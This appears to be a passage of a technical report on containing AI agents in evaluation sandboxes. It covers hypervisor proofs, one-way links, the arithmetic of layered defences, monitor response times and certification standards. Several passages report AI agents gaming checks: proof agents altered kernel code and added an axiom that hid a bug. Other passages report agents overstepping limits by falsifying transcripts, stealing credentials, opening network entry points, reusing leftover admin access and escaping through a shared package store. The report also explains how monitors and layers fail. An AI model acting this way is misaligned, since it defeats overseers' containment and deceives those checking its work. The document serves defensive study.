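In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, which have since grown to 330,000. The theorems cover confidentiality, integrity and correct behaviour, and rule out errors such as buffer overflows. Saidi notes that they assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. In 2026, Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave a more exact list of the operations covered, which is shorter than Mulligan's description of the result as covering all of them. It includes the core calls for managing virtual machines, guest power management and part of the handling of memory faults. Device management and interrupt handling are still to be verified. These gaps are important for sandboxes because the tester Schneier quoted found that even devices as harmless as a display add code for an agent to attack.

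The engine protects customers from one another and from Amazon's staff, whereas a sandbox operator needs to keep an agent inside its sandbox. An agent that took over the unproved part of the hypervisor would still be unable to read another guest's memory, as far as the verified operations go. But it would have left its sandbox, and the consequences would depend on what that part of the hypervisor could contact. The developer could therefore claim a proof that runs cannot damage each other's memory, but not yet a proof of the host isolation sub-claim as written. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, so outsiders could check such interpretations of the theorems.

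Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, applied a similar division to KVM, the virtualisation layer built into Linux. They split it into a small core and a set of untrusted services, so that a proof about the core was enough to establish security properties of the whole. This matters because much sandbox software, including Firecracker, runs on KVM, though the proof does not cover the ordinary version. The evidence for the NOVA microhypervisor is partial. *A Formal Specification of the NOVA Microhypervisor's ABI* defines mathematically what should happen when a guest calls the hypervisor or reads memory, and a proof about the code then has to show that it meets this specification.

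Some proofs address the opposite threat. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) reports a verification of AMD's encrypted virtual machines, based on a formal model of the technology. The property it covers is that the guest stays private and intact even if the hypervisor is malicious. In an AI sandbox, the guest is the potential attacker. Encrypting its memory would not help contain it, and would hide the memory's contents from the monitor.

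### Proofs written with AI

The effort that seL4 took used to be the main reason for not proving more software, but that has changed within a year. As recently as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* described two reasoning models failing on a representative seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of corrections.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how Claude agents were used to formally verify the whole kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like system. The proof took 102 days and runs to 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. It applies to the compiled program, including boot code, on a detailed model of the processor, so it covers several things that the seL4 proofs assume. The work also exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in the processor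 model. The researchers checked the rest of the model by comparing it with an emulator, a simulated processor and a real circuit board, so the proof still relies on tests to show that the model matches real hardware.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox to xv6 and proved that an arbitrary program inside it cannot modify files, except through files that its parent had already opened for it. Like the package store, this exception is access that somebody granted. Their theorems do not yet rule out one process leaking data to another, so they are not evidence that the cluster keeps runs separate.

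The agents sometimes cheated, or came close to it. When one couldn't prove a property of the file system, it changed the kernel's code to make the proof succeed. Another time, an agent added an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, which hid a real bug. The researchers caught this because an automated report listed every axiom that the main theorem used. For a while, the crash-recovery theorem was also empty because it assumed that each restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

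A proof assistant checks the reasoning in a proof, but people still have to check that the statement being proved is the right one. This matters more if the model writing the proof is related to the one that the sandbox must hold. Running the proof assistant also carries some risk. According to *ProofStudio* (2026), which describes a system for using proof assistants in a browser, processing someone else's proof document can execute malicious code, so the system runs each proof assistant in its own virtual machine.

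Other projects give a better idea of cost. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project in which agents produced 125,000 lines of proofs, and estimates the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, with wide variation. At that rate, proving a program of 100,000 lines would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which a large developer could easily afford. In November, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the compiled code behind the Signal messaging protocol. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the proof took four weeks and over six million lines. It covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the company did not disclose the cost.

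Cryptography is well suited to proof because experts largely agree on what the code should do. For most software, as Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*, someone must first write down how the program ought to behave, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. DeepMind's researchers had experts review every specification, and they also put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases the system proved the altered version insecure. This check uses the planted-flaw method from escape testing to test the specification. If the proof still succeeds with a known flaw in the code, the property was too weak. A sandbox developer could run the same check using the escape routes that models used in 2026.

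### Separate machines, missing networks and one-way links

Giving every run its own computer would also make proof easier, because the developer wouldn't have to prove that a hypervisor keeps runs apart, and no two runs would share a cache. The number of computers needed depends on how long runs last. Five million one-hour runs a month would need nearly 7,000 computers working around the clock, compared with about 350 if each could handle 20 runs at once. Each computer would also need a thorough wipe between runs, including its firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware. This could be reasonable for a few thousand hacking tests with a new model, but hard to justify for all of training.

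Removing the network is easier than proving isolation. ProofStudio's virtual machines have no network interface and exchange text with the host through one dedicated channel. In 2026, a Linux networking flaw known as PwnEscape opened a way to attack the hosts of virtual machines, but that route did not exist in ProofStudio's configuration. ProofStudio's designers add that the other connections between guest and host still have to be trustworthy. A machine with no physical route to the internet would also have protected Anthropic, whatever its contractor believed about the settings. Staff would then have to carry in packages and task files by hand and inspect them.

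This kind of isolation removes most of the benefit of using agents for everyday work, because an assistant that cannot reach email, the web or a company's files can do little. It also makes tests less realistic, which is why AISI had opened its network.

One-way links, or data diodes, are a compromise. The usual design is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back whatever the software does. Because the sender never learns whether a message arrived, ordinary internet protocols don't work, and engineers have to send data repeatedly or with error correction.

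An agent's sandbox can't sit alone behind a one-way link, because the model has to send a command and read the result before choosing the next command. The developer would have to put the model's own servers inside the boundary with the sandboxes. Packages and tasks could enter through an inward link, but scores and trained weights eventually have to leave. Adding an outward link would allow two-way communication with the outside, unless a person or a strict filter checks the traffic in one direction.

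A one-way link may be most useful for monitoring records. If logs leave the cluster through one, an agent inside cannot delete or alter them afterwards, and the link interferes little with training. It would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that falsified transcripts at the source, so the logging program has to run where the agent can't control it. The monitor must also treat incoming logs as untrusted, since an agent can write text meant to mislead its readers.

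### What the cluster could prove

Each of the cluster's six sub-claims turns out to be a mixture:

| Sub-claim | Provable today | Only testable | Resting on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host isolation | Separation of virtual machines' memory, for the operations that Amazon's proof covers | Devices, interrupts, firmware and the processor | Installing the verified version on every machine |
| Network | That the written rules allow only the package store | That each machine obeys the written rules | Approving changes, including a contractor's |
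| Credentials | That a run cannot read a key kept in another virtual machine, timing channels aside | That no key is left inside a sandbox, and that each key fails outside its task | Issuing and revoking keys |
| Shared services | The behaviour of a store that serves only a fixed list of files | The store in its present form | Choosing the files |
| Separation between runs | That runs cannot alter or read each other's memory | Timing channels, and marks left in the store | Assigning runs to separate hardware |
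| Detection and shutdown | Very little | How many staged escapes the monitor catches, and how fast a run stops | Acting on an alert |

Proof offers the most benefit for the effort when applied to network isolation. The rules for 50 configurations form a finite list, so a program can check whether any combination of them permits a forbidden connection. A trial connection from each machine then tests whether the machine follows its rules. Detection gains the least from proof, because nobody has a mathematical definition of suspicious behaviour, and the failure at OpenAI in June came after the detection tool had raised its alert.

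Proof could also supply some of the roughly 93% confidence that the developer needed before the first run. Suppose all the other sub-claims were certain, and a complete proof of host isolation rested on five independent assumptions, about the processor, firmware, compiler, start-up code and configuration. The developer would have to be about 98.6% sure of each assumption to reach 93% from the proof alone. Further theorems would not raise the confidence gained from the proof unless they removed an assumption, so the developer might do better to use the next month to check that all 50 configurations match the one in the model.

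## How much protection do several layers add?

Proofs and tests both leave some chance that a barrier will fail, so developers put another barrier behind it, an approach called defence in depth. How much protection the extra layers add depends mostly on how often the layers fail together.

### Five levels in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers have developed the idea furthest. The standard account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), which an advisory group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Early designers relied on physical barriers between radioactive material and the public. In a water-cooled reactor, these are the fuel itself, the cladding around it, the walls of the cooling system and the containment building. Engineers later added levels of equipment and procedures to keep the barriers intact. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl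 in 1986 drew attention to operators' errors, severe accidents and emergency planning.

The resulting scheme has five levels, and the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses it. If one level fails, the next comes into play. The right-hand column below gives a rough counterpart for the invented cluster.

| Level | Purpose in a nuclear plant | Counterpart in the cluster |
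|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Patched software with few features, and tasks that a model can finish with the tools it has |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Notice a run that probes its surroundings, and stop it |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | A virtual machine and network rules that hold after a container fails |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit the consequences | Stop the whole evaluation, revoke credentials and lock away the model's weights |
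| 5 | Limit the harm from releases outside the plant | Warn the affected organisations and help them recover |

A sandbox designer can easily forget level 5, because planning for it means admitting that every barrier may fail. INSAG-10 treats off-site emergency plans, which make up this level, as necessary even when the other levels look strong. It also says that having the other elements in place does not justify running a plant with one missing.

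Redundancy, diversity and independence are easily confused. Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job, such as a spare pump. Diversity means using different designs, so that a mistake in one pump's design does not also disable the spare. Layers are statistically independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that another fails. A designer can choose to add redundancy and diversity, but may be wrong about whether the resulting layers fail independently.

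### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose an attack must get past three layers, and each layer fails against one attack in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several layers at once. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature and improper maintenance among the typical causes in machinery. The simplest way to allow for them is the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each layer's failures comes from a cause common to all the layers. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, the model assumes that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. If each of three layers fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

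βp + [(1 − β)p]³.

With p at 1% and β at 5%, the shared part is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000. The independent part adds less than one in a million. The three layers are therefore about 500 times more likely to fail together than they would be if their failures were independent.

Adding more layers barely helps, because two layers with the same β would already fail together only about 5.9 times in 10,000. A third lowers that rate by only about a sixth, and a fourth would make no visible difference. For the cluster, where the threat model treats every run as an escape attempt, 5 million runs a month would mean five escapes if the three layers were independent and about 2,500 at this β. Reducing the rate of common-cause failures to one in a million would require a β of 0.01%, meaning that only one layer failure in 10,000 had a common cause.

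The 5% is only an illustration. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from long records of past failures, but few such records exist for AI sandboxes. The model is also crude, since a real weakness may defeat only two of three layers. But it shows that once a shared cause dominates the result, removing that cause helps more than adding another layer.

### Why separately built layers fail together

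Layers can fail together even when they share no component and different teams build them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a study of N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the programs' answers, in the hope that different teams will make different mistakes.

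Eckhardt and Lee began with the inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so more programmers get them wrong. Applied to barriers, let θ(x) be the chance that a layer, built in a given way, fails against attack x. Two layers built separately in that way both fail against x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all attacks, the chance that both fail is

p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ and Var(θ) is its variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs from one attack to another. A variance cannot be negative. On average, then, two such layers do no better than p², and they match it only if every attack is equally hard to stop. Eckhardt and Lee thought that condition unlikely to hold in most applications.

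Suppose that 98% of attacks never defeat a layer, while each of the other 2% has a 50% chance of defeating each layer it meets. On average, one layer fails against 1% of attacks, two layers both fail against 0.5%, and three all fail against 0.25%. Using three layers instead of one therefore cuts successful attacks by a factor of 4, rather than the factor of 10,000 expected if the layers' failures were independent across all attacks.

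In the extreme case, the same 1% of attacks defeats every layer and the other 99% defeat none. Each layer then blocks 99% of attacks, but adding more layers provides no further protection.

In a less extreme example from Eckhardt and Lee, each version of a program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A voting system that should fail less than once in a billion would need five versions if their failures were independent, but 17 under the spread of difficulty Eckhardt and Lee assumed. Adding versions can even make a voting system less reliable, because the majority is wrong on sufficiently hard inputs. Barriers in a line avoid this problem because an attack has to defeat all of them, but each new barrier adds code that an agent could attack.

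These averages are calculated as if attacks arrived at random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in the abstract of *Redundancy and diversity in security* that a probabilistic approach is valid for security and that some basic insights from reliability research carry over. But an intelligent attacker changes the calculation by searching for the attacks that the layers handle worst. In the extreme case above, a model that tried 100 different attacks at random would have a 63% chance of finding one that defeats every layer, and it could improve those odds by learning from its failures.

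If two layers come from different methods and have different difficulty functions, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Attacks that are hard for one layer to stop may then be easy for the other, and both layers can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, a network with no outbound cable and a virtual machine have different weaknesses, whereas two hypervisors that emulate the same devices may have similar ones. A developer should therefore choose a second layer for how well it stops the attacks that get past the existing one, even if another candidate stops more attacks on average.

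### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared their answers with those of a separate, extensively tested program.

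Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that this would have happened about 127 times if the programs had failed independently. In two of these cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared failures included programs from both universities. At least two students overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is what Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. They did not blame the specification or communication between the students.

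The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who helped originate N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise. They thought the problem was too small, the 200 tests were too few, and a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

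Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, so the test has to compare failures, and they found no sign that their critics had done this. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which included one of the critics among its researchers and also rejected independence.

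Knight and Leveson's statistical argument is stronger than their critics'. The critics were right that a small problem solved by students cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but Knight and Leveson had said so themselves. They also did not conclude that redundancy is useless. In their data, the average program failed seven times in 10,000, while the average group of three programs taking a majority vote failed four times in 100,000. The groups therefore failed about 18 times less often than single programs, but they would have failed several hundred times less often if the programs' failures had been independent.

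*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, giving the original specification to combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contained them. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, and in 81 of those pairs both failed on exactly the same inputs.

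Voting still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very poor program with 10,469 failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Ron and colleagues call their result strong evidence for the method. It is good evidence that voting protects against an occasional bad program, but much weaker evidence that it protects against mistakes that models have in common.

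A developer who asks one model to write a sandbox's boundary and another to write its monitor needs to know whether the two will fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) argues that measuring how much programs differ in appearance or behavior does not reveal this. Using a different company's model may help, but the developer would still have to measure the effect.

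### What the layers of a sandbox share

The most obvious thing sandbox layers can share is a kernel. Suppose a developer puts each agent in a container, adds a filter that limits which requests the container can make to the kernel, and installs a monitor on the same machine. All three depend on that kernel, so a flaw that gives an agent control of it may defeat them together, and they count as one layer against such a flaw. A virtual machine adds a second kernel, but this helps less if both kernels contain the same flaw.

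Credentials can link layers that share no code. The secrets exposed at OpenAI included credentials for its monitoring sensors, so a single theft threatened both prevention and detection. Agents also used stolen credentials to create public entry points to part of OpenAI's cloud network, which meant that control of an account allowed them to change the network boundary. Checking what each credential around the sandbox could change would have revealed this dependency.

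A shared service can provide a way around several otherwise sound layers. At OpenAI, the package store offered a way around both the sandbox and the outbound network controls because both had to let packages through. A third barrier with the same exception would not have blocked that route.

In its August technical report, OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent, detect and limit attacks. Its plan requires virtual machines for high-risk code and two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. OpenAI also assumes that attackers may take over any single workload, service or machine. This is a better design than the one that failed, but the plan does not specify how independent the two network layers are. If one administrator's account can change both, or both make the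 same exception for a service, much of the benefit of having two layers is lost.

OpenAI adds that agents facing independent controls would have to get past all of them simultaneously. That is true only if a failed attempt forces the attacker to start over from the first layer. In the earlier example of three independent layers that each fail against one attack in 100, an attacker that must defeat all three in a single attempt needs a million attempts on average. If it can keep its position after each success, it needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in all.

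On 19 July, OpenAI's agents, running a different model, regained administrator access to the package store by using material that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI had in effect assumed that each new run started with nothing. Searching the store for leftovers and replacing its keys before the new runs began would have exposed the error. Deleting everything a run leaves behind therefore helps support the case for independence, even though it adds no barrier.

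### Evidence that layers are independent

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that engineers cannot simply assume that separately written programs fail independently when tests cannot establish it. A sandbox developer can still gather useful evidence about whether layers fail together, as long as it does not claim a failure rate of one in a billion.

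A good first step is for the developer to list the dependencies that each pair of layers shares. These can be kernels, hardware, credentials, services, deployment tools or administrators, or a belief that would undermine both layers if it were false. Anthropic's understanding with its evaluation partner was a dependency of this last kind, because both the network settings and the prompts relied on it. If one contractor configures two barriers from the same mistaken instructions, both will probably be wrong.

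Some shared dependencies are too expensive to remove. In INSAG-10's example, engineers may be unable to provide independent levels of defence against a sudden failure of the reactor's pressure vessel, so they compensate with better materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins. The processor may be a similar dependency in the cluster. If so, the developer should test it more thoroughly and disclose the dependency.

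A fault in one component should also lower confidence in similar ones. When inspectors find a deficiency in a component, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also adjusts the estimated chance of common-cause failure in that component's redundant group. If one of the cluster's 50 configurations has an open path, the developer should suspect the other 49 until it has checked them.

The developer can use past failures to set a rough upper limit on β. Suppose the developer collects 60 unrelated failures of one layer from tests and replays each attack with the next layer in place, and the next layer stops all 60. By the rule of three, the shared portion is then below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take 30,000 such failures, which no developer is likely to have.

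Testing one layer with another already lost is more practical. The chance that layers A and B both fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

This is true whether or not the layers are independent, so the developer can measure the second term directly. It can do this by giving the testing model full control of the virtual machine, leaving the outer network controls in place, and checking whether the model can reach the internet. The package store has to be connected as in normal use, or the test would miss the route that OpenAI's agents took.

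Such tests also need far fewer trials. Tests of the whole stack would need about 3 million clean trials to support a joint failure rate of one in a million. If the developer tests each of three layers with the previous ones already lost, it needs to show only that each fails less than 1% of the time, which would take about 1,200 clean trials in total for 95% confidence overall. INSAG-10 recommends several independent levels partly because each can then have a moderate reliability target, which operators can check against experience.

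The figure of 1,200 holds only if the trials are realistic. An attacker who has defeated one layer may have learned something or stolen a credential that a tester who starts past that layer would lack. The layer may also have failed because the attacker was unusually good. The developer should therefore give the tester everything a successful attacker could have collected, and run the trials with models that have broken the earlier layer.

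A developer can find layers that provide no protection by switching off one control at a time, in a copy of the cluster with no real route to the internet, and checking that the others still stop a standard set of attacks. When every control is on, the outermost one can stop attacks before anyone notices that an inner one does nothing. Turning off a single network setting in such a copy could have shown Anthropic that nothing else was keeping its hacking tests offline. On the live cluster, the rule from INSAG-10 applies, so risky runs should stop while any control they depend on is missing.

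### Monitoring has a time limit

A virtual machine protects as long as it holds, but a monitor protects only if someone or something acts in time. For a monitor to count as a layer,

detection time + decision time + shutdown time < time until harm.

Nuclear security has the same problem. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that barriers that detect or delay an intruder are not independent layers, because they all depend on a response. If no guard arrives, a longer delay only postpones the theft. Most severe reactor accidents develop slowly enough for staff to diagnose the fault and restore what has failed, but an AI agent may not give its operators that much time.

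OpenAI's records for 19 July show that a monitor can detect something in time and still fail as a layer of protection. The company's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, early enough to prevent much of what followed. By 14:43 agents were reading stored secrets, and at 15:59 they gained control of another machine. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

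OpenAI has since adopted a rule for handling alerts from the monitors that check its models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the on-call teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

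The most useful change is that staff now pause an evaluation when they are unsure. In June, responders let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the new rule had covered the 19 July alert, it would have required a pause by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before agents began reading the secrets.

An hour would be too long in other cases. On 11 July, 26 minutes after first extracting internal data from Hugging Face, the agents posted its credentials for other agents to use. A monitor that detected only the extraction could have met its notification target and still been too late to prevent the posting. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring system would have caught earlier activity and paged staff more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight, after studying the case closely.

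To support the cluster's sub-claim on detection and shutdown, the developer should stage escapes without warning staff, including at night and on holidays, and time the whole response. The timing should include detection, because AISI's staff took much longer to notice their incident than to stop the runs. An average response time is not enough, because the slowest responses let harm through. If the monitor detects 90% of staged escapes and staff stop 95% of those in time, the layer fails about 14.5% of the time. The developer can multiply that figure by the barriers' failure rate to estimate how often both fail, but only if escapes that defeat the barriers are no harder to detect than the staged ones.

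False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If the monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, the cluster would produce 5,000 false alarms a month, or about seven an hour. If each took 30 minutes to review, three or four people would have to be on duty around the clock. For most training runs, the developer would do better to let the monitor stop a flagged run at once and have people review it later, since losing a harmless run matters little.

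## What do safety-critical industries require before they certify a system?

Certification is a formal decision, usually by somebody other than the builder, that a system meets a published standard. A regulator must accept an aircraft manufacturer's evidence before an airliner carries passengers, and authorities or buyers make similar demands of chemical plants, smartcards and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. By contrast, OpenAI decided for itself when its hacking evaluations could restart, and AISI made its own decision to allow agents open internet access. The industries that rely on certification have spent decades working out how much evidence a given risk calls for, though they have also approved systems that then failed.

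### Aviation software

Most software on civil aircraft follows DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA issued in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one way to comply with its rules. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) sets out what a developer has to do.

The more serious the consequences of a software failure, the more the developer has to show. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes five categories of failure, from "catastrophic", which could mean the loss of the aircraft, to "no effect" on safety. These correspond to software levels A to E. Level A has 71 objectives, Level D has 26 and Level E has none. Higher levels also require more independent verification. At Level A, someone other than the person who did the work has to verify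 30 of the objectives, compared with two at Level D.

Each software requirement has to trace back to a requirement for the aircraft system or have a stated reason to exist. From Level C upwards, the source code also has to trace back to requirements, so a reviewer can check which requirement justifies any piece of code. Sandboxed runs needed to download packages from OpenAI's package store, but they could also leave messages there, and it is hard to think of a requirement that would have justified that.

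Test coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. Suppose a program lets a request out of a sandbox only if it goes to the package store and asks for a download. At Level C the tests must execute every statement, which a single permitted request might do. At Level B they must also make the program both allow and refuse a request, so the developer might add a request to another address. Both tests would pass even if the check for downloads did not work. Level A closes this gap by requiring tests in which each condition, on its own, changes the outcome. That takes a third request, to the store but for something other than a download.

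The developer submits a plan at the start, then a summary of its work and an exact list of the software's parts at the end. It must produce everything else, including test results, if the FAA asks. When the developer later changes the software, it does a change impact analysis to establish what the change affects and which checks to repeat. To reuse old software, the developer has to review its service history. If the new use calls for a higher level than the software was built to, the developer also has to bring the whole development record up to standard. A similar rule might have caught AISI's reuse of an old approval for open internet access.

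DO-178C doesn't explain why meeting its objectives should make software safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA, reconstructed the standard's implicit assurance case. They found that the standard is designed to ensure correctness, and that correct software is safe only if a separate safety process has already produced the right requirements. A developer could follow every step and correctly implement bad requirements. They also found no stated reason why certain objectives are sufficient for the conclusions they support. Experts who revised the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why.

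A sandbox developer that copied the objectives would therefore have a checklist without the reasons behind it, written for a different hazard. But one provision is worth copying unchanged. When software developers add a requirement that did not come from the aircraft system, they must report it to the safety assessors. Under the same rule, an engineer at an AI company who let the package store accept uploads for convenience would have to tell whoever maintains the threat model.

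### Industrial safety systems

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as the controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Industries including machinery, chemical processing and nuclear power have their own versions (IEC, 2022). IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each with a numerical target. The form of the target depends on whether the system acts only when needed or works continuously (Engineers Ireland, *Safety integrity levels*).

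| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, treats one dangerous failure in a billion hours as the lowest rate that anyone may claim.

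Engineers work out the required safety integrity level (SIL) from the risk. If a tank would burst once in ten years without protection, and the company will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years, the controller may fail at most once in every 500 times it has to act, which corresponds to SIL 2. Engineers Ireland also describes a chart for choosing the level, and one possible result is that a single electronic system is not enough.

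A developer that quoted only its failure rate per run could make a modest target sound extraordinary. The invented cluster's claim was at most one failure in 60 million runs. As a chance of failing when needed, that would be 600 times stricter than the strictest figure for SIL 4. But the cluster works continuously, so the hourly column applies. At nearly 7,000 runs an hour, the claim allows one failure a year, or one in about 8,800 hours, which is more than ten times the highest rate allowed for even SIL 1.

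The monitor is different because it has to act only when something else has failed. In the earlier example, it failed to stop about 14.5% of staged escapes, so it would not reach SIL 1 either.

A safety device may sit idle for years with a fault that nobody notices. Engineers therefore test it at fixed intervals, and the interval enters the calculation. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ a year, and a full test every T years finds and repairs them, the device is out of action for a fraction of the time equal to about

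λT / 2,

because a fault lasts half an interval, on average, before the next test. The formula holds when λT is small.

Open paths in a sandbox behave much like these hidden faults. Suppose a mistaken change opens a path in each of the cluster's configurations once every ten years, on average. If the developer tests every configuration once a year, about 5% of configurations have an open path at any moment, and 250,000 runs a month could use one. With a daily test, the share falls to 0.014%, or about 700 runs a month. A program can run the daily test at little cost, but the test finds only the faults it looks for, so it won't catch zero-days.

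To verify a SIL, engineers need more than a failure rate. According to the equipment maker ABB, they also consider the architecture, including how many hardware faults it tolerates, and "systematic capability", which depends on how people designed the system. Failure rates for valves and relays come from long records of parts wearing out. Software does not wear out, so the standard addresses software mistakes by prescribing development and testing methods, which become stricter at higher SILs. An escape through a zero-day exploits a software mistake, so nobody can calculate its rate by adding up the failure rates of a sandbox's parts.

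An assessor reviews the design records, calculations and test results. At SIL 1 the assessor can be another person in the same company, but at SIL 4 the assessor must come from a separate organisation. If engineers modify the system, they must return to the earliest stage of the work that the change affects.

### Security products and the scoring of attacks

Common Criteria, an international standard for security products such as smartcards and operating systems, is designed for products that face attackers, whereas aviation and industrial engineers deal mostly with hazards that are not deliberate. Buyers use it because they may lack the skill to judge a product and may not want to rely on its developer's word. According to atsec (2024), a company that evaluates such products, evaluators check whether the protections are sufficient, meaning they would counter the threats if they worked as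 described, and correct, meaning they do work as described. OpenAI's rules for outbound traffic in May 2026 were correct, since they blocked direct connections, but they were not sufficient, because the package store offered another way out.

Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs. The developer submits a security target, which defines the product's boundary, the threats and the assumptions about its surroundings. At most levels, the developer also submits design documents and test records. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. A laboratory can complete EAL1 without the developer's help, by testing the product against its documentation and looking for publicly known flaws. EAL7 requires a formally verified design.

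The evaluation manual for Common Criteria (2022) requires the version in the developer's tests to match the one in the security target, and evaluators must consider every permitted configuration. They also check which assumptions about the product's surroundings should hold during the test, for example that the product has a single point of connection to a network. Anthropic's hacking tests depended on a similar assumption, that there was no network connection, which nobody checked.

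To decide whether an attack counts against a product, evaluators score the effort it takes:

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and use the flaw | 0 for a day or less | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for closely guarded secrets |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for a month or more, or at least 100 samples |
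| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment | 9 for several kinds of specially made equipment |

An attack that totals up to 9 points is rated "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and 25 or more "beyond high". A product fails if one successful attack scores within the range it claims to resist. In the manual's example, a product that claims to resist attackers of high potential fails because an attack worth 21 points succeeds.

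Suppose a human expert needs two months to find a flaw in the cluster's package store, working on a purchased copy with public documentation and ordinary equipment. The expert then needs only brief access to the real store. The attack scores 7 for time, 6 for expertise and 1 for access, a total of 14. An EAL4 product has to resist attacks of up to 13 points, so the store could hold an EAL4 certificate even though the evaluators knew how to take it over, but it would fail at EAL5. The time score also reflects the two months a human expert needs, and a capable model may need less.

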